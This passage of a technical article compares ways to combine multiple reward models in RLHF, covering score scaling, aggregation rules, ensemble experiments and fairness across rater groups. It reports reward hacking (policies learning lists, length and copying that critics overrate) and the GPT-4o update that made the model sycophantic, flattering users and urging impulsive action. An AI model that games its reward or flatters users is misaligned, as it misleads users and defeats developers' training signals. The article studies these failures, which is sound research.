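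Equal scales also don't guarantee equal influence. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Dividing by the standard deviation is itself a choice of weights, because each critic's weight becomes one over the standard deviation of its scores, which changes from prompt to prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this "implicit reward weighting".

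### Does equal scaling erase strong preferences?

Standardizing a critic's scores within each prompt can remove information about which prompts its group cares about most. Suppose a group cares a lot about medical answers and hardly at all about how a chatbot says hello. Its critic's scores may differ widely between medical answers and only slightly between greetings, but standardizing within each prompt makes the two spreads equal. A compromise is to center the scores within each prompt but divide by a single standard deviation for the critic, calculated over many prompts. The medical gaps then stay larger than the greeting gaps, while a critic whose scores vary widely on every prompt gains no extra influence.

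Even in the opening example, the choice between x and y depends on how the scores are combined. If the critics are well calibrated, critic 1's five-point gap means that 99% of its group would choose x, while the one-point gaps of critics 2 and 3 mean that 73% of each of their groups would choose y. With groups of equal size, 51% of all raters prefer x. Standardizing the scores picks y because two of the three critics favor it, whereas averaging the probabilities picks x because a slight majority of raters do. Neither method measures how much the raters care about the choice.

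Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, taking roughly 6–10% longer per pair than when just choosing the better one. In one test, raters judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favored the model that the rater preferred overall in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

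These figures help to compare improvements across prompts for the same person, but they are harder to compare between people, because a wealthy rater may offer more money for an improvement that matters less to them. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's figures by their standard deviation, which removes differences due to wealth but also removes any difference in how much people care overall. They can justify this because their aim is to learn the developer's own preferences, not to weigh people against one another. A developer who combines rater groups has to decide how to weigh them, and can't derive that decision from a rescaling formula.

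### When equalizing makes rankings worse

Equalizing can do harm even when everyone agrees that the scorers should count equally. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rubric scoring, in which a language model judge scores a response on a list of criteria. They define a criterion's reward gain as its average score for responses that satisfy it minus its average score for responses that don't. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another has a gain of 4, the first has five times as much influence in a plain average.

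They used the true labels to shift and rescale every criterion so that all gains equaled 1. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of candidate sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% with the raw scores to 70.3% with the rescaled scores on one dataset, and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling amplifies noise. If both criteria in the example above have random errors of about 2 points, dividing by the gains leaves errors of 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so most of the noise now comes from the less reliable criterion.

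Unequal gains help when the better response satisfies the high-gain criteria and hurt when the worse one does. On the first dataset, raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

Instead of equalizing the gains, Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores. For each prompt, they pool the scores for all responses and criteria, split them into a low and a high cluster, and use the two clusters' medians as a floor and a ceiling. Scores in between stay as they are. The table gives the percentage of candidate sets that each method ranked entirely correctly:

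| Scores averaged | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Probabilities | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| Based on order only | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Clipped | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Yes-or-no scores do badly partly because they produce many ties. Clipping comes first in every column, but often by a small margin, and switching to the better judge helps far more than changing the method. On PointRubric's separate test data, with Qwen as the judge and equal weights, clipping did slightly worse than raw scores, at 81.0% compared with 81.6%. Clipping made a larger difference in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities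 and 52.2 with clipping.

These scorers are criteria, not rater groups, and the correct ranking is by the number of criteria satisfied. There is no such correct ranking for groups that want different things. The point about noise should still apply, because a critic's scores may have a narrow spread due to poor data, and standardizing them then gives a weak critic more influence. A single floor and ceiling for clipping made sense here because one judge produced all the scores, but separately trained critics would need their offsets removed before clipping.

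### Adding a signal changes the weight of the others

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the model from becoming too agreeable.

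OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on April 28.

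OpenAI did not publish the signals' weights or scales, so it isn't clear whether the new signal was too large or rewarded the wrong thing. But a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. If the algorithm standardizes the total, as GRPO does, adding an independent signal with the same spread cuts the first signal's contribution by 29%. If the new signal's spread is three times as large, the contribution falls by 68%.

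A developer can check for this by removing one critic at a time and counting how often the top-scoring response changes. In the opening example, removing critic 1 changes the winner from x to y, but removing either of the other two does not.

A controlled experiment at Meta shows that user feedback can displace other goals even when no scores are added together. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to predict which chatbot responses would get a heart reaction. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the new critic a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Heart reactions from real users rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both settings. The model's tone became bubblier, and with too much weight on hearts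 it learned to end responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Each critic in that experiment scored its own set of prompts, so their scales did not need to match. Han and colleagues attribute the losses to limited room for optimization, since optimizing more for heart reactions left less room to improve on the other two goals. Rescaling the scores would not have prevented that tradeoff.

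## Choosing an aggregation rule when critics make errors

Suppose that all the critics estimate the same thing, such as how much a typical rater would like a response, and that the developer has already put their scores on one scale. When the scores differ, at least one critic is wrong, and the aggregation rule (the function that turns several scores into one) should produce a score as close as possible to the right one. The developer needs other rules when rater groups actually want different things.

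### Five rules and what it takes to break them

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the scores that n critics give to one response. The table defines five common rules and shows how many faulty critics, in an ensemble of five, could push the combined score up or down without limit.

| Rule | Combined score | Faulty critics needed to push it up | Faulty critics needed to push it down | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
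| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Median | The middle score | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Trimmed mean | The mean without the k highest and k lowest scores (here k = 1) | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Variance penalty | mean − c × variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − mean)² | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics, is the smallest share of faulty inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. As the number of critics grows, the breakdown point of the median approaches 50%, that of the trimmed mean approaches the share of scores removed from each end, and those of the other three rules approach zero.

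The breakdown point reflects whichever direction the combined score is easier to push, but for reward critics the direction matters. Training pushes a policy toward responses with high combined scores, so it mostly finds responses that some critic overrates. The minimum and the variance penalty withstand overrating best. With five critics and c = 0.5, one critic can raise the penalized score by at most 0.125 points above what it would be if that critic gave the average of the other four. However, both rules let a single critic veto any response, either by mistake or because its raters deliberately misreport their preferences.

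Here is an example with five critics and three responses:

| Response | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Critic 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Z | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

The rules combine these scores as follows:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Y |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Z |
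| Trimmed mean | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.97 | Z |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.50 | X |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.598 | −0.126 | −0.002 | X |

Critic 5 disagrees with the others about both Y and Z. If it overrates Y, perhaps because Y exploits a flaw in it, only the mean wrongly selects Y. If it underrates Z, the median and the trimmed mean still select Z, the best response, while the minimum and the variance penalty select X, which is about 0.4 points worse. But critic 5 may be the only one to have detected a dangerous mistake in Z. In that case X is the right choice, and the median and the trimmed mean wrongly select Z because they discount critic 5's low score. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these is true, so the choice of rule depends on which errors the developer expects and how much harm each would do.

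The variance penalty also depends on c, and when c is below about 0.18, the penalty is too weak to stop Y from winning. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value of c that works on one scale is wrong on another. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this scaling problem.

A critic can also lower a response's combined score by raising its own. This happens once its score is more than 1/(2c) above the mean, which is one point when c = 0.5. For example, if critic 5 had given Y a score of 0.3 instead of 4.0, Y's penalized score would have been 0.26 instead of −0.126. This effect helps when the 4.0 is a mistake, but it hurts when Y is excellent and critic 5 is the only one that scores it correctly.

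### Experiments with reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) published an early comparison of these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Overoptimization is reward hacking in which the critics' score keeps rising while the true score falls. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters so that they could measure the true score. This model labeled pairs of responses, and they trained five much smaller critics on the labels, using the same data and settings but different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

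The first test used best-of-n filtering, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat the average single critic, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean eventually led to overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, using the critics' minimum score or penalizing the variance among their scores reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, which keeps the policy near its starting point, stopped overoptimization without making the policy noticeably worse. A single critic needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy much worse. With flipped labels, training on the critics' mean let the policy drift toward responses they disagreed about, and the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold.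 With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They built two kinds of five-critic ensemble. In one, the critics shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each critic started from a model pretrained with a different seed. Each ensemble picked one of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses, and a larger reward model compared that pick with a response from the starting policy. The table shows how often the ensemble's pick won.

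| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The mean ranks first in every column, though never by much. On summaries, varying the pretraining helped more than any change of aggregation rule. These figures are for the largest critics; with the smallest, the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean on summaries. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used tiny critics and noisy labels, and suggests that cautious rules help more when the critics are poor.

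Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all five critics shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy on the mean score, the share of its responses containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, while policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Policies trained with ensembles built from different pretraining runs did all of this too, because every member of those ensembles rewarded it.

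The experiments by Coste and colleagues could not fully reveal errors shared by all the critics. They used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, so if that model and the small critics all overrated lists, adding lists counted as a real improvement. Their conclusion that cautious rules can practically eliminate overoptimization therefore holds for errors that vary between critics, but perhaps not for shared errors.

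### How much caution to use

Training only for the worst case may give mediocre results everywhere, as Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. They also point out that the minimum is only as good as the set of critics it covers. Their alternative is a compromise:

w × (objective under a best-guess critic) + (1 − w) × (lowest objective under any critic)

The critics are output heads on one shared model. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the score, and the head with the smallest standard deviation serves as the best guess.

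This formula is milder because it takes the minimum of the critics' average scores for the policy, not the minimum for each response. Suppose a policy writes X, Y and Z from the earlier example equally often. The lowest scores for the three responses average −0.27, but the lowest average from any one critic is 0.53. Critic 5's high score for Y offsets its low score for Z, but if the high score is the mistake, averaging hides the error.

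Banerjee and colleagues trained ten critics identically and found that they gave the same response very different scores. Their method keeps the mean score but multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of the critics' scores, which penalizes the policy more for making a disputed response more likely. In a simulated choice among three responses, the worst of which had a very noisy score, ordinary optimization left the policy worse than it started 39% of the time. Taking the variance into account cut that to 0.15%. They also used the ten critics to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, eighty times with each method, and the results varied less from run to run with the variance-aware method. Their analysis assumes that each score's error averages out to zero, so it does not cover a bias that all the critics share.

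Training a policy more conservatively at an earlier stage may not protect it from critics' errors later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization to train three versions of a policy, varying how strongly each was held near its starting point. They then continued training each version on grade-school math problems, using the mean score of three critics as the reward. They measured reward hacking by adding up the amounts by which growth in the critics' score exceeded growth in accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

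This is weak evidence that conservative training causes reward hacking. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap between the critics' score and accuracy was negative for most of the training and once reached −3 million, which suggests that Sahoo and colleagues divided by a starting value close to zero. They attribute the result to conservative training making responses less varied, but they measured almost no difference in variety, and the derivation in their appendix suggests the opposite. The more conservative versions also had a stronger KL penalty in the later stage, so the two stages' effects are hard to separate. Since every version trained on a mean, the experiment is not evidence against the minimum or the variance penalty.

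### Weighting confident critics and dropping disputed responses

A rule can also give more weight to the critics that seem most confident. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots, using choices from 100 simulated annotators, each with a random error rate of up to 20%. The critics learned from the annotators' pooled choices, not from one annotator each. Every critic turned its input into a probability distribution, and its weight grew exponentially with the KL divergence of that distribution from a fixed default. A critic that stayed near the default had learned little about the input and got little weight. This method recovered much of the performance that a standard algorithm lost with unreliable annotators. But an extra 2 units of divergence multiplies a critic's weight by 7.4, so a critic that is confidently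 wrong can outweigh the others.

More recent experiments combine language-model judges that score responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. These judges didn't learn from a particular group of raters, but their errors raise the same problem. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used judges to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical and science questions. Their method, RaRE, has two parts:

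1. Each judge gives a probability to every rating from 1 to 5. The judge's expected rating gets a weight of 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of that distribution. A judge that is certain of its rating has a weight of 1, and a judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has a weight of 0.5.
2. If the two judges' ratings for a response differ by more than a threshold, the response gets the average reward of the other responses to that prompt. It then has no effect on training.

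The results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, were:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

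Plain averaging performed between the two judges it combined. Dropping disputed responses improved results for both pairs of judges. GPT-4o mini also graded the test, but the full method still ranked first when a judge from another developer regraded the answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

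The size of the benefit is uncertain, because small changes in the threshold had large and erratic effects. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no responses dropped. Dropping 5% of responses raised the score to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would do more harm than dropping 9%. Differences between training runs probably explain part of it, but the reported confidence intervals for HealthBench don't include them, because they reflect only the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold on prompts from the same benchmark they used for the final test.

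Dropping responses can also remove useful training signal. In the example with critics 1 to 5, a rule that dropped Y and Z would leave only X, so the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may discard the cases in which one judge spots a safety problem that the others miss.

More judges can also do worse than one. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write its own rubrics and then to produce responses that score well on them. A rubric earned a reward if it helped a small judge tell better responses from worse ones. With one judge, the final policy averaged 69.3% across twelve benchmarks. With five judges, it averaged between 66.2% and 67.7%, depending on the rule:

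| Rule for rewarding rubrics | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| One judge | 69.3% |
| Mean score of five judges | 67.3% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
| Vote share, with a penalty for disagreement | 67.7% |
| Mean gap between the better and worse response | 66.4% |
| Mean gap, with a bonus for agreement | 66.2% |

Li and colleagues suggest that combining the judges made the signal less clear because the judges used the scale differently. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the number of judges. When they replaced the single judge with larger or smaller models from the same family, the policy scored between 66.5% and 69.0%. The winning judge was also the one in their standard setup. Three of the four judges they added had only about a billion parameters, and adding weak judges to a better one can easily make the average worse.

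Training with five judges sometimes helped when a new judge applied the finished rubrics. As the new judge, OLMo-3-7B picked the better response in 46.2% of cases on one benchmark when using rubrics from the disagreement-penalty version, compared with 40.2% when using rubrics trained with a single judge. The two versions based on the mean gap did worse than the single-judge rubrics in the same test.

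### Errors that all the critics share

Suppose each critic's error has variance s², and the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean of n critics has n terms for the critics' own variances and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the mean error = (1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) ρ s²] = s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding critics shrinks only the last term. The rest, ρs², stays however many critics there are. With s² = 1, the variance comes to:

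| Correlation between errors | 1 critic | 5 critics | 25 critics | Unlimited critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If critics' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of critics is less useful than two whose errors are independent. The correlation between their scores can't be used instead, because accurate critics have highly correlated scores just from being close to the truth.

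The formula is for the mean, but the other rules don't remove shared errors either. In the earlier example, suppose X contains a list and every critic overrates lists by half a point. X's scores become 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and X now wins under all five rules. The variance penalty doesn't help, because the critics agree about X as closely as before.

Optimization makes this worse. A cautious rule removes the reward for responses that only one critic overrates, so optimization favors responses that every critic overrates. Agreement among critics is therefore weaker evidence that a response is good after training than before. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that critics may agree because they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

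### Different raters or different seeds?

Critics make a better ensemble when their errors are more independent, and training them on different raters seems an obvious way to achieve that. None of the experiments above tests this directly. Coste and colleagues varied random seeds, as did Eisenstein and colleagues, and the experiments with judges varied the language model. The closest evidence is an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), which Eisenstein and colleagues describe. Bai and colleagues trained two critics on separate parts of the preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. The policy's scores from both critics improved, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think the critics were limited in how much they could differ because their base models had learned from the same pretraining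 data, so the gap may understate reward hacking.

There is a good reason to expect different raters to help somewhat. A critic's errors come partly from its base model, partly from biases that nearly all raters share, partly from the particular ratings it learned from, and partly from random choices in training. Changing the fine-tuning seed varies only the random choices. Changing the raters also varies the ratings. Suppose the four sources contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a total variance of 1 (these numbers are invented). Averaging five critics then leaves:

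| What differs between the five critics | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning seed and raters | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning seed, raters and base model | 0.44 |

The second row assumes that each critic has as many ratings as a single critic would have had. If the developer instead divides a fixed pool of ratings among the five critics, each learns from a fifth of the data, and the variance due to the ratings rises roughly fivefold, to 1.0. Averaging brings it back to 0.2, and the total is 0.92 again. Coste and colleagues gave every critic the full dataset because critics trained on less data did worse. Dividing the raters may still be worthwhile because it makes their disagreements visible, but it doesn't make the average more accurate unless the developer collects more ratings.

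The base model probably deserves at least as much attention as the raters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two of their largest critics chose the same best summary out of 64 in 43% of cases when they came from the same pretraining run, compared with 26% when they came from different runs. Those runs used the same architecture and drew on the same body of text, so models from different developers may differ more. But varying the base model can't remove a bias that the raters share, such as choosing longer answers because they look more thorough.

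A developer can measure how independent critics' errors are by collecting several careful ratings for each pair in a test set and checking how often two critics are wrong about the same pair. If each is wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9%. If both are wrong on 24%, they share most of their errors. Comparing this overlap between critics that differ in seed, raters or base model, each trained on the same number of ratings, would show which kind of variety most reduces shared errors. The test set should include responses from the trained policy, since those are the most likely to exploit shared errors.

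## Choosing an aggregation rule when rater groups want different things

Suppose now that every critic's earlier scores for X, Y and Z are right, and that each critic represents one of five equally large groups of users. A score of zero means that a response is useless to the group, and a negative score means that it harms the group.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
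|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Z | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

The median and the trimmed mean still choose Z, which gives groups 1–4 about 0.4 points more each than X does but gives group 5 2.2 points less. With five critics, the median can ignore any two, so it would choose Z even if group 5's score were −1,500. This made the median a good defense against faulty critics, but here it means the developer can overlook 40% of the users, however badly a response harms them.

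Robustness and fairness conflict in this example because the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether critic 5 is faulty or its group is badly harmed. To find out, the developer needs other evidence, such as fresh ratings by members of group 5. If critic 5 predicts those ratings well, the −1.5 is probably accurate and the developer should stop treating it as an outlier.

Training separate critics doesn't by itself protect a minority. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators, then averaged the layers' predictions. On posts that had divided the annotators, the resulting label matched a minority annotator's 30.7% of the time, barely more than the 29.1% for a model trained on majority labels. The study tested classifiers rather than reward critics, and with three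 annotators per post, some minority labels were probably mistakes. Averaging separately trained critics could still lose a minority's preferences in the same way.

### Helping the worst-off group

The max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues optimizes the policy for the group that it currently serves worst. The objective to maximize is

(lowest average score from any group's critic) − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

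At each training step, the algorithm finds the critic that gives the current policy the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score.

The rule takes the minimum of the groups' average scores, so a group's gains on some responses can offset its losses on others. With a negligible KL penalty, the max-min policy for the example writes Z 61% of the time, Y 39% of the time, and never X. Groups 3 and 5 then have the lowest average, 0.63, whereas always writing X would leave group 3 with 0.50. But group 5 gets a harmful response most of the time, because its high score for Y makes up for Z in its average. A developer who thinks nothing makes up for Z has to take the minimum for each response separately, which selects X, or forbid Z.

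*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that max-min amounts to maximizing a weighted average of the critics' scores, using the weights that make the highest achievable average as low as possible. In the example, critic 3 gets 89% of the weight and critic 5 gets 11%, so groups 1, 2 and 4 have no influence, although they make up 60% of the users.

As with the minimum, a critic with a low enough offset would get all the weight. Wang, Gui and colleagues therefore subtract λ × log(average of e^(score/λ)) from each critic's scores, averaging over the starting policy's responses. The adjusted score equals λ × log(the response's probability under the group's own ideal policy / its probability under the starting policy). With this adjustment, the max-min policy is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' own policies, so a developer can train one policy per group in the usual way and then compute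 only the weights, without further reinforcement learning. In tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this matched or beat max-min training with much less computing.

The argument of Chakraborty and colleagues for max-min begins with what they call an impossibility result. Train one policy on a pooled critic and another on a single group's true preferences. The alignment gap is the difference between the two policies' results for that group, including the KL penalty. They prove that

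alignment gap ≥ constant × ε × (1 − the group's share of raters)

where ε measures how much further the group's preferences lie from a reference group's than any other group's do. The constant depends on the critic's features and grows as λ shrinks. So the guaranteed gap is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

The theorem assumes that scores are linear in fixed features. The name "impossibility" is a little strong, because the theorem compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group, and max-min would usually fall short of the tailored policy too. If two groups want opposite answers to a question, no single policy gives both of them what their own policies would. The result shows what groups lose by sharing a policy, but the reason to prefer max-min over other ways of sharing is the egalitarian principle that Chakraborty and colleagues take from social choice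 theory, the study of collective decisions.

Their first experiment used GPT-2 to write movie reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a pooled critic gave positive but long reviews, and max-min gave reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

The second experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, Tulu2-7B, and three datasets of simulated raters, each with two groups. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows how often (in %) the trained policy won:

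| Training | Dataset 1, group A | Dataset 1, group B | Dataset 2, group A | Dataset 2, group B | Dataset 3, group A | Dataset 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled critic, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled critic, A ten times larger | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The minority gains 10 to 15 points over the bottom row, and the majority loses nothing. However, the max-min critics seem to have learned from equally large groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Max-min beats it in all six columns, mostly by 1 to 3 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the pattern is encouraging but the individual differences are not reliable.

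The same idea works without critics. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply it to direct preference optimization, minimizing

the largest, over all groups, of the average loss on that group's comparisons

Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO, unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm with the same abbreviation) keeps a weight for each group. After each comparison, it multiplies the weight of the rater's group by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss, corrects for the group's size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Comparisons from groups that the policy has been predicting badly then count more in later updates. On survey data about opinions in different countries, GRPO improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups.

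Ramesh and colleagues' method differs from max-min training with critics because it adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. The weights determine which group gets more of the training effort.

A group can also have a high loss even when the policy serves it well. If its raters split 60/40 on every pair, no policy can bring its loss below 0.67. Another group whose raters split 90/10 could reach a loss of 0.33, but the worst-case objective doesn't improve when that group's loss falls below 0.67. Noisy or indifferent raters in one group can therefore keep the policy from fitting other groups as well as it could.

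Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances worst-case and average performance. The simplest compromise is a weighted sum of the mean and the minimum. In the example with five groups, this sum favors X over Y if the mean gets less than 43% of the weight.

### A dial from the minimum to the maximum

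A family of rules that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 also covers the range between the minimum and the mean, and extends to the maximum:

combined score = (1/α) × log( (e^(α r₁) + … + e^(α rₙ)) / n )

When α is very negative, the lowest score dominates the sum, so the result is close to the minimum. The result approaches the mean as α approaches zero, and the maximum as α becomes large and positive.

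| α | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.50 | X |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.18 | X |
| 0 (mean) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Y |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.80 | Y |
| +∞ (maximum) | 0.70 | 4.00 | 1.10 | Y |

At α = −1, a small improvement in Z for group 5 raises the combined score about twelve times as much as the same improvement for group 1. Unlike the median, the rule responds strongly to harm, but it still gives some weight to the other groups, which the minimum ignores. The winner changes from Y to X when α falls below about −0.55. That threshold depends on the scale, since doubling all the scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling α. The choice of α therefore reflects a view about fairness only after the developer has decided what a point means for each group.

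Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, compared the minimum, the mean, the maximum and an adaptive version of this formula. In their federated setting, each group keeps its data and sends the server only its scores for the policy's responses. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, with 2,554 multiple-choice questions. The policy was Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, which had to predict how a typical group would divide among the answer options, or rank the options by popularity. Each country's critic compared the output with a prediction of that country's answers.

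The adaptive rule gives each group its own αg:

αg = e^((1 − hg)/0.1), divided by the sum of this quantity over all groups

combined score = log( average over groups of e^(αg × rg) )

where hg is the group's past score. Srewa and colleagues use it only when a fairness index is below 0.9, and otherwise they take the plain mean. The index averages this quantity over questions:

1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores / their mean)²)

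The index equals 1 when all groups score the same, even if they all score badly. It also depends on the level of the scores. Two groups scoring 0.9 and 0.7 have an index of 0.98, but two groups scoring 0.3 and 0.1 have an index of 0.80, although the gap is the same.

The adaptive formula favors badly served groups if higher scores are better. If one group's past and current scores are both 0.9 and another's are both 0.7, an improvement for the second group counts about twelve times as much as one for the first. But two of the six scoring methods measure the distance between the policy's answer and the group's, so lower is better. With these methods, the formula as published favors well-served groups. A group at a distance of 0.05 gets an α more than seven times as large as a group at 0.25. Training did reduce the distances, so the code must reverse the sign somewhere, but the paper doesn't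 say whether it reverses it before computing the weights.

On the ranking task, the clearest results are for a measure that gives credit for each option in the correct position, with the most credit for first place. Each cell shows the average over groups, the worst group's score and the fairness index:

| Rule | Trained on rank correlation | Trained on this measure | Trained on exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
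| Adaptive | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 0.53 / 0.42 / 0.89 |
| Minimum | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.91 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.47 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.90 |
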